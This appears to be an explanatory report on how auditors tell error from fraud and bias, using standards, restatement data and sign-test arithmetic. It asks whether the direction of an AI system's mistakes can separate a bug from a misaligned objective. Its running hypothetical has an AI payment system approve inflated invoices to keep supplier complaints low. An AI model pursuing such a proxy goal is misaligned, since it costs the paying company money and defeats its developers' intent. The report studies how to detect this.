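# Error, fraud and the direction of mistakes: can auditing methods tell a software bug from a misaligned objective?

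## What do auditors mean by error, fraud and bias, and what corresponds to them in software?

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's financial statements, the accounts in which a company reports what it earned, owns and owes. The company's managers prepare these accounts, but lenders, shareholders and other outsiders have to decide how far to rely on them. An outside accountant, the auditor, therefore checks them against evidence and publishes an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. When the auditor finds a wrong figure, someone may have made a mistake or may have put it there on purpose, and the figure looks the same either way.

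Developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. When a system keeps producing wrong outputs, it may contain an ordinary software fault, or it may be pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. Auditors cannot see intentions, so they look for signs of them. One sign is the direction of the mistakes, meaning whether they keep favouring the same party. Whether this method can work for AI systems depends on what auditors mean by error, fraud and bias, and on whether software has anything that corresponds to them.

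### What an audit can establish

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). According to its July 2025 fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, auditors use its standards in more than 130 jurisdictions. National bodies republish the international texts, sometimes with local additions, so an Australian or Philippine standard can have the same wording as the international one.

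The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), the Australian edition of the general standard ISA 200, states that the purpose of an audit is to raise readers' confidence in the accounts. The auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or from error. A misstatement is material, roughly, when it could change what a reasonable reader decides. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Auditors usually test samples rather than every transaction, and many of the documents they see come from the managers whose accounts they are checking. Most of their evidence is therefore, in the standard's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive". An auditor's opinion does not certify each number, and the auditor has no duty to find misstatements too small to matter to the accounts as a whole.

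Auditors assume that their evidence will be incomplete and that some of it may come from a person with a reason to mislead. The profession therefore expects them to exercise "professional skepticism", which the IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) describes as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence.

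### Misstatement, error and fraud

A misstatement is a difference between what a financial statement reports and what the accounting rules require. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, applies the term to more than amounts. For example, a company that lists a loan due in three months among its long-term debts has misstated its accounts even if the sum is right. The standard lists causes that include inaccurate data processing, omissions, overlooked facts, and judgments by management that the auditor considers unreasonable. Some misstatements are beyond doubt, but others exist only because the auditor disagrees with a judgment, so whether they are wrong is a matter of opinion.

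The definition does not depend on why the figure is wrong. ISA 240 (Revised), the international standard on fraud, deals with that question. The IAASB issued it in July 2025 (FRC, *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment*, 2026), and it applies to audits of financial statements for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The FRC published the UK version on 30 April 2026, with the same starting date (FRC, 2026). For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the standard first applies to the audit of its 2027 accounts.

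The *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, reproduced in full by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), distinguishes misstatements due to fraud from those due to error by whether the underlying action was intentional. It defines fraud as an intentional act by one or more people, inside or outside the company, that involves "the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". Error is not in the standard's list of definitions, but the distinction implies that it means an unintentional misstatement. Accountants sometimes use the word more loosely. IFRS Community's *Accounting Errors*, a guide to the international accounting rules, lists bugs in accounting software among the causes of error but also includes some errors that result from fraud. This report follows the auditing usage, in which error excludes fraud.

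Suppose a company delivers goods worth two million euros on 3 January but dates the sale 30 December, so the revenue is counted in the wrong year. A clerk may have misread the delivery note, or the sales director, whose bonus depended on the year's revenue, may have told the clerk to change the date. The ledger entry and the correction are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in what the director knew and wanted, which the ledger doesn't record.

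The direction of a wrong figure does not by itself show whether the cause was fraud or error. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text gives examples of managers who fraudulently inflate profit to obtain a bank loan and others who reduce it to pay less tax. The direction therefore means little until the auditor knows who gains. ISA 240 (Revised) lists the circumstances that usually accompany fraud: an incentive or pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets the person justify it. The standard acknowledges that auditors may be unable to observe the attitude, and that in areas of judgment, such as accounting estimates, they will find it difficult to determine whether fraud or error caused a misstatement. People who commit fraud forge documents and coordinate their stories, so a clean-looking file is weaker evidence that there was no fraud than that there was no error.

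Auditors distinguish fraud from error even when the correction is the same because, under ISA 240 (Revised), a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence and casts doubt on everything else the same people supplied. Even a small fraud by a senior manager ordinarily counts as material, unlike an honest mistake of the same size, because the auditor has been relying on that manager's word elsewhere. This part of the reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. Someone who finds a defect in a program can repair it and go on trusting the parts that do not depend on it, but finding that a system has been pursuing the wrong goal is a reason to recheck even the outputs that looked right.

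Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, auditors may identify or suspect fraud, but they do not make legal determinations about whether it occurred. If they suspect fraud, they must ask questions, reconsider the risks and, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, decide whether to do more work.

### Bias, the category in between

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates about the future, such as how many customers will fail to pay, how long a machine will last, or what a lawsuit will cost. Each estimate has a range of defensible answers, and a manager has to pick one.

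Management bias is a lack of neutrality in such choices. This definition comes from ISA 540 (Revised), the standard on estimates, which is reproduced in the Philippine AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*. Bias may be intentional or unintentional. For example, a finance director who badly wants the company to reach its profit target may sincerely believe that nearly all the customers will pay. Auditors also have to consider whether management's judgments indicate bias when taken together, even if each is reasonable on its own. If the defensible range for warranty costs is 8 to 12 million euros, a figure of 8 million is acceptable on its own. But if the company has also chosen the lowest defensible figure for bad debts, lawsuits and repairs, the pattern may indicate bias, and the standards treat it as a reason to investigate.

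Management bias is fraudulent where there is an intention to mislead. The AASC text includes this rule in its requirement on bias in estimates, and the IAASB staff repeat it in their account of the revised standards. The term "bias" describes the direction in which judgments lean, not the reason. Bias does not always produce a misstatement. When it does, the misstatement is fraud if somebody meant to mislead and error otherwise, and the auditor will often have identified the bias well before knowing which it is.

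### The counterparts in software

A defect, or bug, is a fault that makes software behave differently from how its makers intended. A misaligned objective is a goal that an AI system pursues and that its developers did not intend. The distinction matters mostly for systems that developers train instead of programming line by line. In training, developers show a model examples or score its outputs, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the results improve, so nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up following.

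Suppose a company pays its suppliers' invoices, first through clerks and later through software, and sometimes pays the wrong amount. In this example, the auditors' categories and their nearest software counterparts are as follows.

| In the accounts | In software or an AI system | Do the mistakes lean one way? | Does anything aim at the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk's slip: two digits change places | A random fault: a transmission glitch garbles one amount | Not on average | No |
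| A wrong formula, applied thousands of times | A repeated defect: the program adds the tax twice | Often | No |
| An unintended tilt in judgment: clerks give familiar suppliers the benefit of the doubt | A tilt learned in training: a model picks up that habit from the clerks' past decisions | Yes | No |
| Fraud: a manager inflates payments to a friend's firm | Pursuit of a misaligned objective: a system approves inflated invoices because paying them keeps complaints low | Usually | In the first case a person does; in the second, observers can only infer it |

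Auditors already distinguish between the first two rows. The *Glossary of Terms* (2025) from IAASA, the Irish audit supervisor, defines an "anomaly" as a misstatement that is demonstrably not representative of the others in its population. The FRC standard warns that other misstatements may be evidence of more, for instance when one came from a valuation method that the company applied widely. A program also applies a method widely, so a single fault in it can produce ten thousand wrong payments, all in the supplier's favour, without anyone having intended them.

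People can also commit fraud through software, which is different from the case in the last row. ISA 240 (Revised) mentions managers who modify a program's logic to hide their actions. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, automation may reduce inadvertent error but does not remove the risk that management overrides the automated process, and the intervention may leave little or no visible trace where systems transfer data automatically. If an employee rigs the payment program, the result comes from the employee's intention rather than from any objective of the program's own. An investigator who looks only for bugs or misaligned goals will miss that intention.

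### Where the correspondence is weak

The comparison in the last row of the table is the weakest. In auditing, fraud requires a person who deceives others for gain. The payment system in the example deceives nobody, and it may log every inflated invoice it approves in a file that anyone can open. It gains no money, and the supplier who benefits may not know what the system is doing. The only part of the auditors' definition that still applies to software is that something steers towards the wrong result.

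Even intent means something different in software. A manager's intention is a fact about the manager, whether or not an auditor ever finds it, and investigators can look for it by interviewing colleagues, reading messages and sometimes obtaining a confession. People infer an AI system's objective from its behaviour. Saying that the system's objective is to keep complaints low describes a regularity in what it does across many situations. Asking the system about its goals produces another output that someone has to interpret. The reasoning can become circular if an investigator notices that the mistakes favour suppliers, concludes that the system has the goal of pleasing suppliers, and then cites that goal to explain the mistakes. The conclusion adds something only if it also predicts behaviour that the investigator has not yet seen.

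The distinction between the third and fourth rows is also less clear for machines. In people, unconscious and deliberate bias are distinct, at least in principle. A model that copies lenient clerks and a model that aims for fewer complaints may both result from the same kind of training, and for a while they may approve the same invoices. If suppliers stopped complaining about low payments, the first model would go on overpaying, whereas the second would have no more reason to. It is uncertain whether real systems fit clearly into either row, and many may fall in between.

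A further difficulty in every row is that a misstatement is judged against written accounting rules, while a software defect is judged against what the software's makers intended. For an AI system that answers open-ended requests, the makers may never have spelled out what they intended. Unless the right output is known, nobody can tell in which direction the actual output was wrong.

### Random, systematic, deliberate

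Two distinctions run through the table, and evidence that settles one of them can easily pass for evidence on the other.

Mistakes are random when they scatter around the right answer and systematic when they tend in the same direction. Suppose the mistake on invoice *i* is *b* + *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *b* is the same on every invoice and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random part that averages zero. Over *n* invoices, the random parts largely cancel. If they are independent and have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of σ, their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√*n*. With a standard deviation of 10 euros and 10,000 invoices, that is 10 cents. A defect that adds 50 cents to every invoice would be undetectable on any single one, but it would move the average mistake five standard deviations from zero, which chance could not plausibly explain. Auditors can therefore calculate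 whether mistakes are random or systematic if they have enough comparable cases and know the right answer.

The calculation cannot separate systematic mistakes from deliberate ones. It would give the same result if an employee had added the 50 cents to benefit a supplier that the employee partly owned, because it estimates *b* but not the cause of *b*.

Conversely, deliberate misstatements need not all lean the same way. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text describes smoothing, in which managers overstate or understate provisions, the sums set aside for expected costs, to make profit look steadier than it was. Reported profit is then too low in good years and too high in bad ones. Over a decade the misstatements may cancel almost exactly, even though they all served the same purpose, and a check only of whether profit was too high on average would then miss them.

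An auditor who finds that mistakes mostly go in one direction therefore has a reason to keep looking, but not yet an explanation. With an AI system, the auditor has no one to interview whose intention could settle the matter, and has to infer the suspected goal from the system's behaviour. Can a consistent direction in a system's mistakes, alone or with other evidence, show that the system is pursuing a wrong objective rather than just containing a defect?

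## What do auditing standards say when misstatements lean one way?

Auditors have rules for when the misstatements in a company's accounts lean in one direction, for instance when nearly all of them raise profit. The most detailed rules apply to companies whose shares trade in the United States, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing standards. Most of these rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, adds a check of past estimates against what later happened.

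### From a list of misstatements to a suspicion

Under AS 2810, the auditor must list every misstatement found during the audit unless it is clearly trivial. A misstatement is clearly trivial if it is inconsequential by any measure of size, nature or circumstances, both alone and together with others. If there is doubt, it goes on the list. The auditor must also estimate the total misstatement in the accounts tested, which is usually larger than the amount found. If an auditor checks a tenth of a company's invoices and finds sales overstated by 20,000 dollars, a simple projection gives a total of about 200,000 dollars. The auditor then gives the list to management, which can correct the accounts.

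Under paragraph .19, an auditor may not assume that an instance of error or fraud is isolated. This matters for direction because a lean is visible only across several misstatements. An auditor who explains each one separately (the clerk was new, the invoice arrived late) could dismiss twenty without noticing that all twenty raised profit.

Under paragraphs .20 to .23, the auditor considers whether the misstatements might be signs of fraud. If a misstatement may be intentional, and its effect could be material or is hard to determine, the auditor must look for further evidence on whether fraud has occurred or is likely to have occurred. The auditor also reconsiders how far to trust the people involved and whether some of them may be working together.

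Under AS 2401, an auditor who finds evidence that fraud may exist should report it to an appropriate level of management without waiting for proof, even if the matter is only a minor theft by a junior employee. If senior managers are involved, the auditor should report directly to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit.

### Selective correction and offsetting entries

Paragraph .25 gives four examples of management bias. Two, bias in estimates and bias in the choice of accounting principles, concern how managers prepare the accounts. The other two concern what managers do after the auditor shows them the misstatements.

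One is selective correction, in which management fixes only the misstatements whose correction raises earnings. Suppose an auditor finds ten misstatements. Five understate profit by a total of $0.9 million and five overstate it by the same total, so reported profit is correct. If management corrects only the five understatements, reported profit will be $0.9 million too high. This lean toward higher profit comes entirely from management's choice of which misstatements to correct.

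Selective correction is therefore better evidence about intent than the misstatements themselves. Management knew about the remaining five because the auditor had pointed them out. Even so, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out why management didn't correct them, and the reason may simply be cost. Correcting a very small misstatement can cost more than it is worth, for example if the company would have to build a system to calculate the right amount. AS 2810 accepts this as a consideration, but it adds that if management seems to have already built a system that calculates the immaterial misstatement, that may be a sign of its motives. In that case, cost no longer explains why the company left the figure uncorrected.

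The other is the offsetting entry. The auditor reports that profit is 0.5 million too high, and a few days later the finance department discovers an unrecorded gain of 0.5 million, which cancels the correction. Most large companies probably have both unrecorded gains and unrecorded losses, but a search that starts when profit is about to fall and stops when the gap has closed will turn up mostly gains. Every new entry can be correct and the set still biased, because nobody looked for the entries that would have lowered profit.

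Besides checking that the new entry is correct, the auditor therefore has to determine why nobody found the underlying misstatement earlier, consider what this implies about management's integrity, and do more work on the risk that other misstatements remain undetected. Messier and Schmidt (2018) warn that, in some circumstances, auditors may respond to client pressure by adjusting or waiving material offsetting misstatements, which makes the published accounts worse.

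### When every estimate is reasonable

Estimates are harder to judge because a set of them can lean one way without containing any misstatements. Under paragraph .13, a figure inside the range of reasonable estimates is ordinarily not a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different figure. If the figure is outside the range, the misstatement is the difference between it and the nearest reasonable figure. Suppose the evidence best supports a warranty provision of 10.0 million dollars, and anything from 9.0 to 11.0 million is reasonable. A company that books 8.8 million has a misstatement of 0.2 million, although its figure is 1.2 million below the best-supported amount.

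Under paragraph .27, the auditor instead compares each estimate in the accounts with the best-supported estimate. If each estimate is reasonable but the differences all push earnings the same way, the auditor must consider whether management may be biased.

In this example, which ignores tax, a company has four provisions, measured in millions of dollars. Last year it recorded each one at the amount best supported by the evidence, so any shortfall now raises this year's profit.

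| Provision | Best-supported amount | Reasonable range | Amount booked | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs | 10.0 | 9.0 to 11.0 | 9.4 | +0.6 |
| Lawsuits | 6.0 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 5.6 | +0.4 |
| Site clean-up | 4.0 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 3.7 | +0.3 |
| Customer refunds | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 7.7 | +0.3 |
| Total | 28.0 | | 26.4 | +1.6 |

None of the four is a misstatement under paragraph .13, but together they add 1.6 million to profit. If the company had booked lawsuits at 6.4 and refunds at 8.3, each difference would have been just as large, but together they would have added only 0.2 million.

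Suppose the auditor has also found uncorrected misstatements that overstate profit by 0.6 million, and the materiality threshold is 2.0 million. Under paragraph .26, an auditor who identifies bias must consider whether its effect, together with the uncorrected misstatements, makes the accounts materially misstated. Here the total is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 million, which is above the threshold. Paragraph .26 gives no formula for the effect of bias, so this example counts the full 1.6 million difference from the best-supported amounts, because paragraph .27 concerns the same differences.

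The outcome depends on how the auditor views the 1.6 million. If the auditor decides the four differences reflect bias, the total is over the threshold and the auditor can press for a correction without knowing whether anyone meant to mislead. If the auditor decides they are ordinary differences of judgment, only the 0.6 million counts, and the accounts pass with the total well below the threshold.

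Management could also raise the warranty provision from 9.4 to 9.7 million, which would bring the total down to 1.9 million. But under paragraph .14, a total close to the threshold is itself a warning, because undetected misstatements could push it over. The auditor would also want to know why management raised the provision only to 9.7 million.

### Swings between years and the use of hindsight

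Paragraph .27 also covers changes over time. If a company's estimates were grouped at one end of their ranges last year and at the other end this year, the auditor must consider whether management is using the swing to reach a result it wants.

A swing in provisions from high to low affects profit more than a steady lean. Suppose the same company had booked high provisions in a good year, at 10.6, 6.4, 4.3 and 8.3 million, a total of 29.6 million. The next year is poor, and it books the 26.4 million in the table. The best-supported total is 28.0 million in both years, so the underlying costs have not changed, but the fall in provisions raises the poor year's profit by 3.2 million. All eight figures are within their ranges. A company that kept its provisions 1.6 million too low every year would gain only in the first year, because afterwards the shortfall would be the same at the start and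 end of each year. An auditor who looks at only one year's accounts could miss the swing, so last year's position within each range matters.

These comparisons all rely on the auditor's opinion of the best-supported amount, whereas the retrospective review in AS 2401, paragraphs .64 and .65, uses outcomes. The auditor takes last year's estimates in significant accounts, choosing those where there is a risk of fraud, and compares them with what happened. If the company set aside 9.4 million for warranty repairs and the repairs cost 10.1 million, the estimate was 0.7 million too low. A single shortfall means little, but if repairs have cost more than the provision in each of the past six years, the auditor has reason to doubt this year's figure too.

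The PCAOB does not intend the review to second-guess the auditor's conclusions from the year before, which rested on the information available then. Management deserves the same allowance, because a good forecast can turn out wrong, and several can turn out wrong for the same reason. A recession may leave more customers unable to pay and more suppliers in court, so that three or four estimates fall short at once because of one surprise. A lawsuit may also take years to settle, and until then there is no actual cost to compare with the provision.

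### What the auditor does about a lean

If the review does suggest bias, the auditor has to consider whether the circumstances behind it create a risk of fraud. One example is information that managers ordered changes to the estimates to hit an earnings target. An auditor who suspects that a misstatement is intentional looks for more evidence. Misstatements that lean one way are therefore a reason to check for bias, but the standards never allow the auditor to conclude from direction alone that there was fraud.

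Four estimates on the same side are not very unusual, even at an unbiased company. If each estimate were equally likely to fall above or below the best-supported amount, independently of the others, all four would fall on the same side one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). In practice, estimates are seldom independent, because the same people often make them from the same economic forecast, so unbiased companies probably produce such clusters more often than that.

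AS 2401 warns against reading too much into suspicious signs. A missing contract may have been misfiled, a ledger may fail to balance because of an honest mistake, and an employee who alleges fraud may be wrong or have a private motive. Auditors must assume neither that management is dishonest nor that it is honest.

In practice, the auditor asks for an explanation and then tests it. Suppose the finance director says the warranty provision is low because the company has switched to a more reliable parts supplier. The auditor can check when the new contract began and how often the new parts fail. If they do fail less often, one of the four differences has an innocent explanation, and the best-supported amount may need to come down. If the company changed suppliers only last month, and most of the products under warranty contain the old parts, the explanation fails. That still doesn't prove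 fraud, because the director may have been careless or over-optimistic.

Auditors' suspicion of fraud grows mainly from evidence other than the direction of the misstatements. An appendix to AS 2810 lists matters that may raise the auditor's assessment of fraud risk, including last-minute adjustments that significantly change the results, vague or inconsistent answers, altered documents, and frequent changes in estimates that do not seem to follow from any change in circumstances. An auditor can find all of these without knowing which way the misstatements lean. They concern how the figures were produced, and the direction of the misstatements helps the auditor decide where to look for them.

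### The international standard

ISA 540 (Revised), the international standard on estimates, likewise has auditors look for bias across judgments even when each one is reasonable on its own. The Australian edition, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 540*, has separate guidance on "indicators of possible management bias". Both "indicators" and "possible" make this weaker than a finding of bias.

India's standard, which follows an earlier version of ISA 540, is more explicit about this limit. Under the text reproduced in Taxmann's professional guide *Management Bias in Accounting Estimates under SA 540*, indicators of possible bias are not themselves misstatements when the auditor judges whether individual estimates are reasonable. An auditor therefore cannot reject the 9.4 million warranty provision just because the other three provisions are low as well.

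This agrees with the American position on individual estimates. Paragraph .26 of AS 2810 concerns the accounts as a whole, where estimates that are each acceptable may still have a combined effect that matters if they lean the same way. According to the *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the PCAOB considered the newly adopted international standard when it revised its own standard on estimates. The American rules are more useful for studying direction because they describe particular patterns, such as the swing between years and the selective correction, while the international rules rely more on general indicators.

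### Does looking for bias distract from imprecision?

The 2019 revision was meant to make auditors pay more attention to management bias. This could lead them to overlook estimates that are wrong simply because the amount is hard to measure. Suppose a company faces a lawsuit that could cost anything from 2 to 20 million dollars, and it books the midpoint, 11 million. An auditor who looks only for bias would find no problem with that figure, but it could be wrong by 9 million, more than four times the 2.0 million threshold in the earlier example.

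Three experiments by Van Landuyt, published in January 2021 as *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors’ sensitivity to measurement imprecision?*, suggest that auditors do make this mistake. In the first, participants played auditors in a simplified setting that emphasized either bias alone or bias and imprecision more evenly. When managers had relatively weak incentives to distort the figures, participants in the bias-only setting reduced their vigilance more than those in the balanced one. A plausible explanation is that they took the absence of a motive as a sign that the estimate was safe, although weak incentives don't make a lawsuit easier to value.

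The second study reversed the emphasis, and stressing imprecision did not distract participants from bias in the same way. The third gave professional auditors a more realistic case, and emphasizing only bias led them to neglect imprecision too. This last result matters most for audit practice, since people playing auditors in a simplified game might behave differently from professionals. The case was still much simpler than an audit that lasts months and involves a whole team, so the size of the effect in real audits remains uncertain. Van Landuyt recommends balanced attention to bias and imprecision, and does not suggest that auditors should stop looking for bias.

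An auditor should therefore ask both how wide the reasonable range for each important estimate is, compared with the materiality threshold, and where management's figure falls in that range. If the range is wide, the auditor needs better data or a better method, even if the figure is in the middle. A figure near the edge of a narrow range may matter little by itself, but the auditor should still include it when comparing the estimates.

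The test for a lean also fails if management's figures influence the auditor's best-supported amounts. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a guide for auditors of smaller companies, warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. Suppose an auditor who has already seen the 9.4 million warranty provision settles on 9.6 million as the best-supported amount, when an unbiased reading of the evidence would have given 10.0 million. The apparent lean in that provision shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 million, and the total in the example falls from 2.2 to 1.8 million, below the threshold. An independent estimate helps only if the auditor does not build it on management's assumptions. PCAOB inspectors still find auditors who have not identified the significant assumptions behind an estimate, and these auditors are unlikely to notice if the assumptions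 are all optimistic.

There is some evidence that companies respond when auditors pay attention to combined bias. In *Management bias across multiple accounting estimates*, Seidel, Simon and Stephens (2020) found that manufacturers in their sample that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts tended to have more total profit-raising bias across several estimates. The association weakened after the PCAOB issued standards that directed auditors' attention to bias across multiple estimates. But companies then made more use of unexpected exclusions from "non-GAAP" earnings, a profit figure that a company calculates by its own rules alongside the official one. Auditors examine this figure less closely. The shift is consistent with some managers moving the bias to where auditors were less likely to find it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

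A lean is only a reason to investigate, so its value depends on whether auditors follow it up. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, reported in January 2025 that in 23 of the 32 audits it examined, the auditor had not obtained enough suitable evidence to address one or more fraud risks. It also found that auditors did too little to adapt their procedures to the risks they had identified. In the United States, the auditing board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards cover audits outside the PCAOB's remit, approved a new fraud standard on 20 August 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*).

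## How strongly does a one-sided pattern point to intent?

Auditing standards give no measure of how strongly a one-sided pattern of mistakes points to intent. An auditor can calculate part of the answer from a list of the mistakes. The rest depends on how often unintentional mistakes are also one-sided, and thousands of corrected company accounts provide evidence on this.

### Seventeen mistakes out of twenty

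Suppose an auditor finds 20 mistakes in a company's invoices, and 17 of them favour the company. If each mistake were as likely to hurt the company as to help it, like the toss of a fair coin, there would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, equally likely outcomes. Of these, 1,140 have exactly 17 mistakes in the company's favour, 190 have 18, 20 have 19, and one has all 20. The probability of 17 or more is therefore 1,351 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0013.

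Statisticians call this a sign test because it uses only the sign of each mistake (for or against the company), not its size. The probability of 0.0013 applies only if the auditor decided beforehand to look for mistakes in the company's favour. An auditor who would have found 17 mistakes against the company just as striking should double it, to 0.0026. An auditor who tests 1,000 companies whose mistakes are equally likely to go either way should expect about one to have at least 17 in its favour.

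Even with these allowances, chance is a poor explanation for the 17. But the test measures only how badly the coin-toss model fits, and that model assumes that the mistakes are independent and that each is equally likely to go in either direction. Both assumptions can fail even if nobody intended the result.

### Why root causes are the units to count

A root cause is the single fault or decision that produces a group of mistakes. Suppose the auditor traces the 20 mistakes back and finds only five root causes.

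| Root cause | Mistakes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated price list | 9 | The company |
| A discount missing from one customer's file | 5 | The company |
| A wrong exchange rate | 2 | The company |
| A typing slip | 1 | The company |
| A delivery charge left off one type of order | 3 | The customers |

Once the price list was out of date, all nine invoices that relied on it were bound to be wrong in the same direction, so together they count as one observation. That leaves the auditor with five observations, four of which favour the company. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the probability of four or more out of five favouring the company would be (5 + 1) / 32, or 0.19. If the same overworked clerk keeps both the price list and the customer files, even five overstates the number of independent observations.

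The same thing happens on a much larger scale in restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. In *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, Scholz studied 10,479 restatements announced between 2003 and 2012. Leases were involved in 252 of the 2005 restatements, or about 16%, compared with 4% over the whole decade. The SEC had sent out a letter clarifying the lease rules in February 2005, and companies that had misapplied them then corrected their accounts at around the same time.

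A later and larger cluster of 1,155 restatements resulted from a single SEC staff statement in April 2021, according to Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*, a law firm's summary of research by the Center for Audit Quality. The statement concerned warrants (rights to buy shares) issued by special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money to buy a business. The Center excluded these restatements from its total of 5,793 for 2013 to 2022. Had it included them, a sixth of its sample would have come from one root cause. Smaller clusters are easier to overlook. *Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that the annual number rose from 434 to 479 in 2024, and that former clients of a single audit firm, BF Borgers, accounted for most of the rise.

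Clusters like these can change how one-sided a whole data set looks. Callen, Livnat and Segal, in *Accounting Restatements*, found that about 20% of the restatements that changed income in their sample raised it. An earlier study by Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz found 35%. To explain the difference, Callen and colleagues point to restatements of how companies accounted for unfinished research acquired when buying another company. These mostly raised income, and they made up 23% of the sample from which the earlier study drew.

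Restatements with the same label do not always have the same cause, though. Scholz attributes 116 restatements in 2006 to the backdating of stock options, in which a company records options as if granted on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. The companies all misstated their accounts in the same way, but each picked its own dates, so someone studying managers' intentions would have good reason to count the cases separately.

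Counting by root cause also has a drawback, because it can give a deliberate scheme no more weight than a typing slip. A sales director who decides once to date January's sales to December may produce 17 false entries, but they have a single root cause. The auditor therefore has to look at what each cause is as well as the direction of the errors it produces. An auditor who has traced all 17 entries to the director's instruction no longer needs a sign test to infer intent.

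### Comparing three explanations

Mistakes can also be independent and still fall mostly on one side, if the process that produces or corrects them lets favourable ones through more often. For example, staff may check a surprisingly low profit figure twice but accept a surprisingly high one. So the auditor has at least three explanations to compare: chance, a process that is unintentionally one-sided, and a deliberate aim.

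An auditor can compare the explanations by asking how probable each one makes the mistakes that were found. The likelihood ratio, which is one of these probabilities divided by another, measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. The chances of 0.8 and 0.9 in the table below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a real process or fraudster could have almost any value above one half.

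| Explanation | Assumed chance that a mistake favours the company | Probability of exactly 17 out of 20 | Probability of exactly 4 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 0.5 | 0.00109 | 0.16 |
| One-sided process, no aim | 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.41 |
| Deliberate aim | 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.33 |

If the 20 mistakes are independent, they favour a deliberate aim over no lean by about 175 to 1. An auditor who considered only those two explanations would feel almost certain of fraud. But the mistakes barely distinguish a deliberate aim from a one-sided process, with a ratio of about 0.93 to 1, very slightly in favour of the process. If the auditor counts the five root causes instead of the 20 mistakes, the first ratio falls to about 2.1 to 1 and the second to about 0.80 to 1.

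More data would help only slowly. With these illustrative chances, each independent mistake in the company's favour multiplies the odds of an aim rather than an innocent process by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Each mistake the other way multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.2, or one half, so one unfavourable mistake cancels almost six favourable ones. Even 20 favourable mistakes out of 20 would give only about 10.5 to 1. If there were an aim, the auditor would typically need around 80 independent root causes to reach 20 to 1, and few audits can turn up that many. If the innocent process also had a 0.9 chance of producing a favourable mistake, no number of mistakes would distinguish the two.

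An auditor also needs a starting probability to use a likelihood ratio, because the same evidence should be less persuasive when fraud is rare. Scholz found signs of fraud in about 2% of restatements. As an illustration, suppose the auditor starts by giving a deliberate aim a probability of 2%, and a one-sided process and no lean 49% each. If 17 of 20 independent mistakes then go in the same direction, the probability of no lean falls to 0.5% and that of a one-sided process rises to about 96%. The probability of a deliberate aim rises only to 3.6%.

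The starting probability can vary widely. A study for the U.S. Treasury found that fraud was a factor in 29% of restatements in 1997 and 2% in 2006. Starting from 29%, with the remainder split equally, the same 17 mistakes would raise the probability of an aim to about 43%. The result here therefore depends far more on the auditor's prior view of how common fraud is than on the pattern.

### How far company accounts lean

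This depends on whether innocent processes lean as much as 0.8. There is strong evidence of some lean among companies in general. Kinney and Martin (1994), in *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial-Reporting*, reviewed nine data sets of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors propose before a company publishes its accounts. The data covered more than 1,500 audits over 15 audit years and included clients of all of the six largest accounting firms of the time, in a broad range of industries.

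The adjustments overwhelmingly lowered earnings and assets, so the managers' draft figures had usually been too high. The average total adjustment was two to eight times the smallest amount that would have made the accounts materially wrong. Kinney and Martin infer that without audits these companies would have tended to publish materially inflated figures. The downward pattern is clear, even though the adjustments leave out misstatements that auditors agreed not to correct.

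It is very unlikely that most of those companies were committing fraud. So a client whose mistakes mostly raise profit is like the average client in that respect. To treat the pattern as a warning sign, an auditor would need to know that it is stronger in this client than in others, and comparing the client's mistakes with an even split cannot establish that.

Restatements also correct overstated income more often than understated income. Scholz had data on the income effect of 4,703 restatements, of which 2,422 lowered income, 770 raised it and 1,511 left it unchanged. Leaving out those with no effect, as a sign test does, 76% lowered income, close to the illustrative 0.8. The median decrease was 15% and the median increase was 14%, so the two groups differed much less in size than in number.

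Among restatements that changed income, the share that lowered it barely moved, from 79% in 2005 to 77% in 2012. The share of all restatements that lowered income fell from 61% to 36% over the same period, but nearly all of that drop came from a growing number of restatements with no effect on income, such as corrections to the cash flow statement.

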